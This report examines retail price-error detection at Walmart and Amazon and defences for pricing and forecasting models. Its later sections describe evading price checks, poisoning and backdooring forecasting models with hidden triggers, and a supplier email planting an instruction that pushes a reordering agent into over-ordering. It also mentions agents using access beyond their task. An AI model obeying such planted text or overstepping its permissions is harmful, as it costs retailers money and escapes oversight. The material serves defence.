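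Staff couldn't investigate every alarm, so the system ranked products by possible loss. For a price that is too low, the estimate is the gap between it and the highest comparable figure, multiplied by the stock. If 90 kettles go on sale at $2.80 while a rival charges $30, the estimate is $2,448. For a price that is too high, the estimate is the lowest comparable figure multiplied by the stock, which assumes that nothing sells. If that figure is the kettles' $20 cost, the estimate is $1,800. The system uses the larger of the two estimates. Because both are multiplied by the stock, stock can affect the ranking more than the size of the error does.

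The live check blocked only the most serious price changes, and a specialist then corrected the data or set a price by hand. The daily check sent a support team as many alerts as the team could handle, and the team's verdicts became training data for later models.

In the first two months, the daily check produced 5,205 alerts, of which staff resolved 1,625. A review typically took a week or two. The reviewers judged 53.5% of the resolved alerts to be real errors, well short of Walmart's 80% target. Walmart then re-examined 100 of the supposed false alarms and found that about 49% were real errors. Reviewers had dismissed alerts where the price and cost were right but a rival's price was wrong, even though that error could distort a later price. Adjusting for this raised the estimated share of real errors to 76.2%.

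### MoatPlus and the marketplace

Independent sellers set the prices on Walmart's marketplace, and Walmart has no reliable figures for their costs or stock. *A Marketplace Price Anomaly Detection System at Scale* (Sarpal, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes MoatPlus, a system that calculates a price ceiling for each product without relying on those figures. If an offer exceeds the ceiling, Walmart removes it from the website and notifies the seller, who can lower the price or dispute the decision.

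The ceiling is calculated from reference prices, which can include rivals' prices, the manufacturer's suggested price, and Walmart's in-store and online prices. An earlier system picked one reference and multiplied it by a constant, so a single bad reference could make the ceiling wrong. For example, if the software mistook a rival's $140 coffee machine for the kettle, a 20% tolerance would give a ceiling of $168.

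MoatPlus first looks for faulty references. It compares each one with the median marketplace price, adjusting for kinds of reference that are usually higher than others. It then calculates how closely the references cluster. Three decision trees use these results and past prices to determine whether to discard a rival's price, a historical price or a marketplace price. In this example, they should discard the $140 reference.

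Another model estimates the probability that each remaining reference is the closest to a reasonable price, and MoatPlus uses these probabilities as weights in an average. A rival's price may be more reliable for a book, which has an ISBN, than for a T-shirt, which is harder to match. Suppose a rival charges $29 for the kettle, Walmart's shops charge $28 and the manufacturer suggests $35, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average is $29.90, and a 20% tolerance gives a ceiling of $35.88.

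The engineers wrote rules of thumb to label the decision trees' training data so that they wouldn't have to pay people to do it. One rule labels a rival's price as wrong if it is too far from the average price customers recently paid. More than 90% of the products in the catalogue had no such average because nobody had ordered them.

The table shows results for about 128,000 products with at least one reference that the decision trees classified as faulty. The last column gives the median gap between the estimated reasonable price and the price customers paid.

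| Method | Errors found | Alarms that were right | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 51% | 84% | 50% |
| Plain average of all references | 62% | 91% | 28% |
| Weighted average of all references | 69% | 88% | 22% |
| Plain average without faulty references | 70% | 87% | 21% |
| MoatPlus (weighted, without faulty references) | 72% | 86% | 19% |

Sarpal and colleagues highlight a 46.6% improvement for products with at least one wrong reference. The share of these products with an accurate estimate rose from 24.8% to 71.4%, an increase of 46.6 percentage points. A plain average already reached 67.8%, so much of the improvement came from using more than one reference.

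These tests measured accuracy against the prices customers had paid, so they provide little evidence about products that rarely sell. MoatPlus also does not flag prices that are too low. After launch, staff planned to review up to 50 removed offers a day, which would show how often Walmart removed an offer unfairly but not how many overpriced offers it missed.

### A language model as price checker

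Amazon researchers have tried using a language model to judge whether a price is too high. In *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* (Sartipi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an older model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet selects similar products and decides whether each is better or worse than the one being checked. If a kettle is being checked, a better kettle at a much lower price suggests that the first is overpriced, while a worse kettle at a higher price suggests that its price is reasonable.

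The researchers varied how large a price difference had to be before it counted as evidence.

| Minimum difference | Overpriced products found | Alarms that were right | Earlier false alarms avoided | Share of popular products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 67% | 53% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% | 76% | 7.8% |
| 75% | 0% | no correct alarms | 95% | 2.4% |

The 30% minimum found the most overpriced products but repeated nearly half of the false alarms that Amazon's internal systems had raised. Higher minimums repeated fewer false alarms but missed more overpriced products. The first two results come from only 40 products, so they are rough. The human experts often disagreed about which prices were too high.

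Each check cost about 10.5 cents and took more than a minute and a half. At that rate, checking a million price updates would cost about $105,000, so the method is better suited to a shortlist of suspicious prices. It also produces a written explanation, which a reviewer can check faster than an unexplained score.

### Limits, approvals and freezes

Retailers can also use much simpler controls. An employee on Amazon's British seller forum advises merchants to set a minimum price that covers the product's cost, Amazon's fees and the profit they want. With a cost of $20, fees of $4 and a profit of $1, the kettle's minimum price would be $25. A false rival price of $21 could then pull the retailer's price down only to $25. But if rivals really are selling off the same kettle at $21, the retailer will lose sales until someone changes the minimum.

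A false alarm can stop a marketplace seller's sales of a product. According to *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from the software company Repricer.com, Amazon deactivates a listing if its price goes outside the seller's own limits. Walmart told sellers in its *Marketplace Newsletter* (2022) that a corrected item would typically reappear within 48 hours. A seller that normally sells 70 kettles a week at a profit of $8 each would lose about $160 in 48 hours.

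Setting price limits by hand is impractical for a large catalogue. *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization* (2024) estimates them from past pricing decisions. The method makes a product's permitted profit margin depend only on its current margin, so managers can understand the limits. But if past prices include undetected errors, the limits may be wrong too.

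A retailer can also limit how fast prices change. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that sets daily discounts for about 200,000 products on Tao Factory, a marketplace run by Alibaba. The discount can change by at most 20 percentage points a day and can't exceed 50%. Under these rules, a $28 kettle that cost the retailer $20 could fall to $22.40 on the first day, $16.80 on the second and $14 on the third. A manager would have a day to notice before the price fell below cost. A limit on daily changes therefore works best with a price floor, and it also slows the response when a large price cut is justified.

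Retailers can also require approval for large changes. *Guardrailed Elasticity Pricing*, a 2025 paper on subscriptions, proposes switching to a fallback price whenever a recommendation breaks a limit, then asking a manager to approve any exception and logging it. The main drawback is the staff time this takes. Walmart's reviewers resolved about 27 alerts a day after the 2019 launch. If one in a thousand of its million daily updates had needed approval, managers would have faced 1,000 decisions a day.

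A freeze stops all automatic price changes. It would be useful when a shared fault affects many products at once, as when a repricing tool cut sellers' prices to a penny. But a freeze leaves wrong prices in place if they are already live, so the retailer needs a way to restore the last trusted ones. The freeze also blocks correct changes. If a supplier raised the kettle's cost by $5 and the retailer could have passed this on without losing sales, a two-week freeze would cost the retailer $700 on 140 kettles.

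### When the check itself is wrong

Sellers often complain that marketplaces use bad reference prices. In *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, a thread on Amazon's European seller forum, a merchant wrote that Amazon had deactivated a £149 product and suggested a price of £50, which was below cost. Another seller replied that Amazon had last sold the product for £50, in April. The thread doesn't include Amazon's account, but an old clearance price could easily cause this kind of mistake.

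Price ceilings can also break competition law when the company that sets them competes with the sellers. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), found that Amazon calculated variable price caps from current and past prices on its own site and elsewhere. Amazon removed offers it classed as pricing errors and made other high-priced offers less visible. In February 2026 the authority banned the practice and ordered Amazon to give up €59 million, according to Linklaters' *Amazon's price control scheme prohibited*.

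Jones Day's *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026) notes that the authority made an exception for "excessive" prices but didn't define the word in its press release. The decision isn't final, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on January 26, 2027 (Schebitz, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*, 2026).

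The Bundeskartellamt also objected that sellers couldn't see how Amazon set the caps. Publishing the formula would help honest sellers but also show dishonest ones how to stay just within the limits. The case concerns independent sellers' prices, so it doesn't stop a retailer from checking its own.

### What if someone causes the error on purpose?

Walmart built both systems to catch mistakes, and neither paper tests them against someone trying to avoid detection. The weaknesses described here are inferences from the published designs.

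An attacker can make changes that are too small to stand out. Suppose a rival posts a false price of $21 for the kettle, and the retailer's software responds by cutting the retailer's price to a $22 floor. With the same assumptions as before, the three scores in the 2019 model add up to about 7, compared with 231 or 706 for the typing errors. A threshold low enough to catch this would probably also flag many ordinary promotions.

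Slow changes are even harder to catch. A price that falls by 1% a day never makes a suspicious jump, but after 30 days the $28 kettle costs $20.71. Comparing each new price with the average past price helps, although the average gradually falls too. In Naveiro's forecasting experiment, a gradual change in sales got past a supermarket's monitor in much the same way.

A marketplace seller could also find the ceiling by raising its price until Walmart removes the offer. If the ceiling is somewhere between $30 and $62, six well-chosen prices would locate it to within 50 cents. But each removal would lose the seller some sales and leave a record, and the ceiling may soon change.

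Changing several inputs together could cause errors in both systems. MoatPlus rates reference prices as more likely to be right when they are close to one another. Suppose Walmart doesn't sell the kettle itself, and a merchant controls both a website that counts as a rival and most of the marketplace offers. If the merchant charges $60 everywhere, the reference prices match and the ceiling could rise to $72, unless the price history reveals the manipulation.

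In the 2019 system, an attacker could mislead reviewers by falsifying two of the five figures. When two figures score high and three score normal, the published procedure flags the cost as the likely error and adds the three normal-looking figures to the review list. Reviewers would then investigate four correct numbers, and neither of the false ones would be on the list.

False reference prices could also get an honest competitor's offer removed. In the MoatPlus example, replacing the rival's $29 with a false $15 lowers the weighted average to $22.90 and the ceiling to $27.48. If the decision trees don't discard the false price, Walmart would remove honest offers at $28. The competitor could dispute the removal, but would lose sales in the meantime. Something similar may already happen without any deception. In a reply to an Amazon notice about pricing errors, a seller complained of losing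 the featured position on a product page because others were selling below the brand's minimum price.

Human reviewers can still miss wrong prices. Walmart's reviewers in 2019 tended to dismiss alerts about incorrect competitor prices, which are among the easiest inputs for an outsider to falsify. Those errors would then be missing from the examples used to train later models. An attacker could also target many products with little stock, since each would rank low on the reviewers' list even if the combined loss was large.

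Reference prices based on real purchases are harder to fake. EcommerceBytes' *Walmart Sets Rules on Promotional Pricing for Marketplace Sellers* describes a 2022 rule for checking the "was" price a seller shows next to a discount. One measure Walmart accepts is the median price customers paid over 90 days. If 900 people bought the kettle at $28 in that time, an attacker would need more than 900 purchases at a higher price to raise the median. For a product with three sales, four such purchases would be enough. The rule also allows checks against past offers, which a seller could inflate for free by listing the product at a high price that nobody pays.

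A retailer could also estimate a reasonable price from the product's description. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) train language models to predict a range of likely prices from text. A false price on a rival's website wouldn't affect the prediction directly, but on a marketplace the seller often writes the description and could exaggerate the product's quality.

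To tell an attack from a mistake, a retailer would also have to look at who benefits. An attacker's false prices should keep helping the same people, while typing errors should help different ones. If one reseller buys most of the discounted kettles every time a suspicious rival listing appears, this is stronger evidence of an attack than the size of the price change. Neither Walmart system, as published, uses information about who bought the product.

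## How can the data, models and agents be protected?

Price checks catch a bad price after the software has produced it. A retailer can also guard the data its software learns from, make its models harder to mislead, and restrict what its agents may do. Most experiments on these defences use traffic, weather and electricity data, so they give only a rough idea of how well the methods would work on sales data.

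### Recording where data came from

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in four countries. It is for organisations that use AI in daily operations, mainly those in defence and critical infrastructure.

The agencies recommend recording where each piece of data came from, and every later change, in a ledger that people can add to but not edit. A hash, a short code calculated from the data, changes if anyone alters even a single figure. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so it shows who approved the data. The agencies also advise checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the training and search for the change.

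If each till signs its sales at the end of the day, an insider who later lowers Saturday's figure from 50 to 40 can't produce a matching signature, and the next training run stops. This would block the attack in Naveiro's supermarket experiment if the insider had to rewrite sales that the tills had already signed.

But a signature only shows who sent a record, and the record may still be false. The till signs a reseller's fake purchase like any other sale. Suppliers can sign their cost files to stop an outsider from sending a forged cost of $2 for the kettle in their name. A dishonest supplier can still sign a false delivery date, although it would have trouble denying later that it sent it.

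Signatures also take work, because a large chain would have to manage keys for thousands of tills and suppliers. An expired key could halt training even without an attack.

### Checking scraped prices

Rivals don't digitally sign the prices on their websites, so a retailer needs other ways to check them. The agencies describe two attacks on data collected from the web that could also affect scraped prices.

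An attacker can buy a web address that has expired but is still on a list of data sources, then change what appears there. The NSA estimates that an effective attack on one collection of images could cost as little as $60. A retailer that tracks hundreds of small shops could have the same problem when one of them closes and a stranger buys its web address.

In the second, the attacker changes a page just before a scheduled copy and changes it back afterwards. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A rival that knew the retailer collected prices at 2 a.m. could post a false price at 1:55 and remove it at 2:05. If the retailer instead collected prices once a day at a random time, it would have only a 1 in 144 chance of collecting a false price posted for ten minutes. Software that checks prices every few minutes would still collect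 the false price, but it would also collect the corrected price sooner.

The agencies suggest trusting a fact from uncurated web data only when many sites agree on it. If three rivals list the kettle at $29, $30 and a false $21, the median is $29, and an attacker would have to control two of the three sites to move it far. This method works less well for prices than for most facts, because one shop can really cut its price when the others don't. A retailer that waits for rivals to agree will be slow to match that cut.

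### Gradual changes

The guidance also covers drift, the ordinary change in data over time that makes a model less accurate. The agencies say slow changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack.

Looking for abrupt changes is risky advice for a forecasting team, because the attack that got past the monitor in the supermarket experiment was the gradual one. Many abrupt changes in shops also have innocent causes, such as promotions and heatwaves. If kettle sales fall slowly, a better test might be whether payments fell too and whether nearby shops sold fewer kettles.

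### Records that are hard to fake together

As in the supermarket example, an insider who changes the sales records also has to make the payments and the stock count match. To hide 30 false sales of the $28 kettle, the insider would have to remove 30 kettles from the shelf and make the bank's records show another $840.

The table lists the records that should disagree after different kinds of tampering. These are inferences from how the records fit together, not test results.

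| Tampering | What should disagree |
|---|---|
| An insider adds or deletes sales | Payments and the shelf count |
| A supplier reports a larger shipment than it sent | The count at the warehouse door |
| An intruder changes only the forecasting software's copy of the sales | The till records |
| A reseller buys kettles and returns them | Refunds, if the model still counts the sales |
| A supplier buys its own product and keeps it | Nothing, though names and addresses may repeat |
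| A shopper looks at a kettle many times without buying | Nothing |

Counting stock takes staff time, but a shop can count a random sample of products. Suppose it stocks 5,000 products and counts 50 each night. If an insider has falsified the sales of 200 products, the shop has about an 87% chance of counting at least one of them on the first night. If the insider has falsified only one, the chance is 1% a night, or 19% over three weeks. Theft and scanning errors would make either kind of attack harder to recognise.

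### Filtering bots before training

A retailer can remove bot visits from its data before training a model on it. The agencies similarly recommend removing suspicious data points before every training run.

In the earlier example, 100 scraper visits on top of 500 human ones lowered the kettle's recorded purchase rate from 30% to 25%. A filter that removes 90 of the scraper visits raises the rate to 29.4%. If the filter also discards the visits of 50 real shoppers who looked quickly and left, the rate rises to 32.6%, and the model overestimates how well the kettle sells at that price. Filtering the data does less harm than blocking the visitors, because a shopper mistaken for a bot can still buy.

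Determined attackers adapt to filters, as the people who hoarded airline seats did.

Shopping agents may cause a bigger problem. *The Missing Security Layer in Agentic AI in Retail*, published in April 2026 by RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality industry's security group, predicts that agents and bots will make up most of the traffic to retailers. Filters that look for human typing and mouse movements would then be little use. An agent comparing kettles for a customer is a bot, but the customer's demand is real, so a retailer that filtered out all bots would train its models on data from a shrinking share of its customers.

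### Training models on attacks

Adversarial training is meant to make a model resist false live data by training it on examples of attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) first train a forecasting model on genuine data. They then search for false inputs that cause large errors without setting off an alarm, and train the model again on those inputs paired with the true outcomes. For the kettle, a training example might show last week's sales as 60 instead of 70, paired with the actual sales for the following week.

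This defence reduced the error under attack by up to 10%. Without an attack, it raised the error by about 6% on San Francisco traffic data but lowered it on two other datasets. Keeping a model secret is a weak defence by itself. Anand and Pappas also found that an attack with no access to the model could cause at least a third more error than a standard attack that used the model's parameters but moved in small steps.

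A 10% reduction is small compared with the damage in some other tests. Zhang and colleagues more than quadrupled one foundation model's error on sales data without access to its parameters, and they left defences to future research.

### Removing a hidden trigger

Other researchers have studied backdoor attacks on forecasting models, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. For example, an attacker might falsify a chain's records so that three days of unusual kettle sales always come before a large jump. After training, the attacker could recreate those three days of sales to cause a false jump in the forecast. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because their data doesn't contain the trigger.

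Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted 13 defences from other kinds of AI to forecasting and found that most did little. An attacker usually poisons only some of the series in a dataset, such as some shops' sales, so the signs are faint when a defence examines all the series together. The models also learned the poisoned examples as easily as the clean ones, which defeated methods that look for examples that are unusually hard or easy to learn. The defences that helped somewhat needed data known to be clean. TimeGuard instead picks out the parts of each series that look most reliable, trains the model on those first and gradually adds more.

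SafeTime, a newer defence, looks for the false pattern that an attacker wants a model to learn. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, reason that a model will learn a false jump in sales only if the jump keeps appearing in the training data. If an attacker has falsified the records of 90 shops out of 300, SafeTime searches for movements that recur more strongly than the usual pattern at that time of day, and flags the shops where they occur. It then estimates those shops' sales from the other 210 and uses the estimates as the values the model learns to predict. The odd days that came before the false jumps stay in the data, but jumps no longer follow them.

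The table shows average results against one attack across five datasets and six forecasting models. The attack succeeds when the forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the actual outcome. Without any trigger, forecasts met this condition 15.1% of the time.

| Defence | Attack succeeds | Change in error on untriggered data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Further training of the finished model | 78.3% | +2.9% |
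| TimeGuard | 31.1% | +3.9% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | −8.0% |

SafeTime improved ordinary accuracy here because the poison had already damaged it. With no attack to remove, it raised the average error by at most 0.22% on four of the datasets and by 4.4% on weather data, where it wrongly flagged eight of 21 series. In one test with a different attack on the weather data, SafeTime tripled the error on untriggered data.

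Obioma and colleagues also let an attacker practise against SafeTime. On electricity data, the attacker gave up 95 of 96 poisoned series and kept a working backdoor in the last one. In a shop, that might mean controlling the forecast for one product, which would rarely be worth the effort. A bigger concern is an attacker who can alter a data feed shared by every shop, because SafeTime needs most of the series to be unaltered. It also relies on predicting one series from the others, which works well for traffic sensors and electricity customers, but kettle sales in one shop may depend more on local promotions and stock.

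Neither defence was built for a gradual fall in recorded sales that has no trigger. For pricing, the algorithms of Kalupahana and colleagues and of Castiglioni and Stradi provably limit the loss from false records, but only in simplified theoretical markets.

### Changing the process instead

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) argues that most companies should keep the model as it is and change how they use it. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and the result is usually less accurate on data that has not been tampered with.

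They calculate how much accuracy a company could give up in exchange for robustness. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on honest cases, and 100 of its 10,000 predictions are attacks that always succeed. It makes 495 errors on the 9,900 honest cases and 100 on the attacks, for a total of 595. A robust model that is 94.05% accurate on both honest cases and attacks also makes 595 errors. Below that accuracy, the company is better off with the ordinary model, even before counting the cost of training.

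This assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the robust model breaks even at about 86% accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ this much, for example when a bank lends to a fraudster who moves the money abroad.

Their alternatives include signing training data, restoring an earlier version of that data after an attack, requiring a person to approve model updates, and auditing a random sample of predictions. They also suggest using simple rules to restrict when a prediction takes effect.

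The false kettle listing is a good test of a retailer's protections. A rival lists a kettle it doesn't have at $21, and the retailer's software cuts its own price from $28 to the $22 floor. Each kettle costs the retailer $20, so its profit per kettle falls from $8 to $2. At ten sales a day, the retailer loses $60 a day, or $420 over a week, less the profit on any extra sales the lower price brings.

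A robust pricing model can't detect a false $21 price from the number alone, because a real $21 price looks exactly the same. Training it to ignore any price far below the rest would make it miss real bargains too. A process rule can use other information. Before following a rival's price, the software could check that the rival's site lets a shopper add the kettle to a basket and offers a delivery date. Staff could also place occasional test orders to check whether the rival accepts orders and then cancels them.

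The retailer could instead wait 24 hours before following any large cut, but this would save only $60 of the $420, because a false listing that stayed up for a week would still pull the price down on the other six days. The retailer would also lose a day's sales to rivals whose cuts were genuine.

In this case, Raff and colleagues seem to be right. A cheap check on stock defeats the cheapest form of the attack, so the rival would have to sell some real kettles at $21. If it does, a price floor limits the loss.

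Their argument is weaker for data poisoning, which they rate "unrealistic" for the average company. They mostly consider an attacker who alters data the company already holds, and signatures work well against that. But a retailer's shoppers and rivals create new training data every day through ordinary trade.

Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, for companies that are especially valuable targets, and for firms whose models many customers rely on. The maker of a shared repricing tool or a forecasting service would belong to the last group, so a retailer might reasonably expect its software supplier to build stronger protections than the retailer builds for itself.

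### Setting limits on agents

Process rules matter even more for agents, because nobody has found a reliable way to stop a language model from being fooled. RH-ISAC's main concern is that agents inherit the permissions of the employees who set them up. A login controls who can enter a system, but employees also use judgement about what to do there. An agent may use any tool that seems relevant, so a supply-chain agent might open the financial systems simply because it has access.

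RH-ISAC proposes giving each agent only the permissions its task needs. A separate layer of software between the agent and the retailer's other systems would enforce those permissions and let the retailer trace which agent took an action, for whom, and within what limits. RH-ISAC wants this control outside the model because retailers use models from several companies, and the models' own features for choosing tools don't enforce a retailer's policies.

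A limit on order size reduces the damage from an attack but doesn't make the model any harder to fool. Suppose the layer lets the reordering agent buy at most 140 kettles a week, twice the usual sales. If a supplier's email contains a planted instruction to order 400, the layer rejects the order. An instruction to order 140 instead of the correct 80 would still get through, leaving the retailer with $1,200 of kettles it didn't need.

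The layer could also help stop people from using an agent's permissions to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. If a shop assistant asks an agent with the purchasing manager's login to order $10,000 of stock, the layer could check whether the assistant is allowed to spend that much.

RH-ISAC's article gives advice but doesn't report a test or a deployment. A little evidence comes from the AI-run shop in Anthropic's office, where compulsory checks helped more than a second AI agent did.

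### What OWASP and NIST add

OWASP's GenAI Security Project, an open community of security specialists, gives similar advice for all industries. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) lists hijacked goals, misused tools, and abused identities and privileges among the main risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls the underlying principle "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. The recommended measures also include human oversight and strict checks on what the agent reads, which RH-ISAC's article leaves out.

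In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new ranking of risks for software built on language models, based partly on thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, which RH-ISAC worries about, now ranks third. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said security should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled. Wilson works for a security company, and security vendors sponsor the project.

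OWASP has also taken over a technical standard that could make RH-ISAC's proposal easier to carry out. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines points in an agent's software where a company can apply its own rules while the agent is working. The same rules should work with agents from different suppliers, which would suit a retailer that uses several.

NIST is taking a broader approach by adapting its general catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI, including single agents, groups of agents, and predictive models. The version for predictive models is probably the most relevant to pricing and forecasting because it covers training data, model settings, and what a system is allowed to do. So far, NIST has published an annotated outline of that version.

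### Working without the software

Any of these defences can fail, so a retailer also needs a way to keep ordering stock if they do. M&S kept its shops stocked by hand in 2025, so manual ordering is a tested but expensive fallback.

A shop might reduce the cost of a disruption by keeping an offline copy of its last trusted orders, with product codes and suppliers' phone numbers. It could then repeat those orders after counting the stock on its shelves. This might work for weeks for products with steady sales, such as kettles, but it would work badly for strawberries or Christmas goods.

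After a poisoning attack, the retailer would need a model trained before it. Suppose the retailer retrains every week and keeps the last four versions. If the attack began six weeks ago, all four were trained on false data. Storing more versions costs little, but an old model doesn't reflect recent demand, and retraining it on the same records would poison it again. If the false data came from one supplier or one group of accounts, the retailer could use the ledger of data sources to remove those records and keep the rest.

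A retailer's supplier may learn of an attack before the retailer does. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires many cloud providers, IT service companies and food wholesalers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. These companies must also tell customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to disrupt the service. A subtle change to a forecast might not count as significant, so a retailer may want its contract to cover tampering with data and models as well as outages. The 2025 government guidance also advises buyers to consider asking suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems contain no data they know to be compromised.

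### What retailers describe

Walmart's engineers have described price checks the company used and reported their error rates. M&S, the Co-op and Ahold Delhaize have said publicly that they shut down systems to contain attacks. These measures protect against mistakes and break-ins, but none of the companies presented them as a defence against someone feeding false data to a model.

Retailers may have other defences that they keep private because the details would help attackers. But IADS's *The speed gap* (2026), a summary of an article from the retailers' own security group, RH-ISAC, reports that retail and hospitality companies are introducing AI faster than they are developing effective security for it.

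Trade bodies were still discussing what to do about shopping agents in spring 2026. At RH-ISAC's April conference, the session *The Evolving Retail AI and Tech Policy and Risk Landscape* (2026) included a policy director from the National Retail Federation, the main US trade body. According to the programme, the session would cover how companies could reduce cyber and fraud risks as they adopt such agents.
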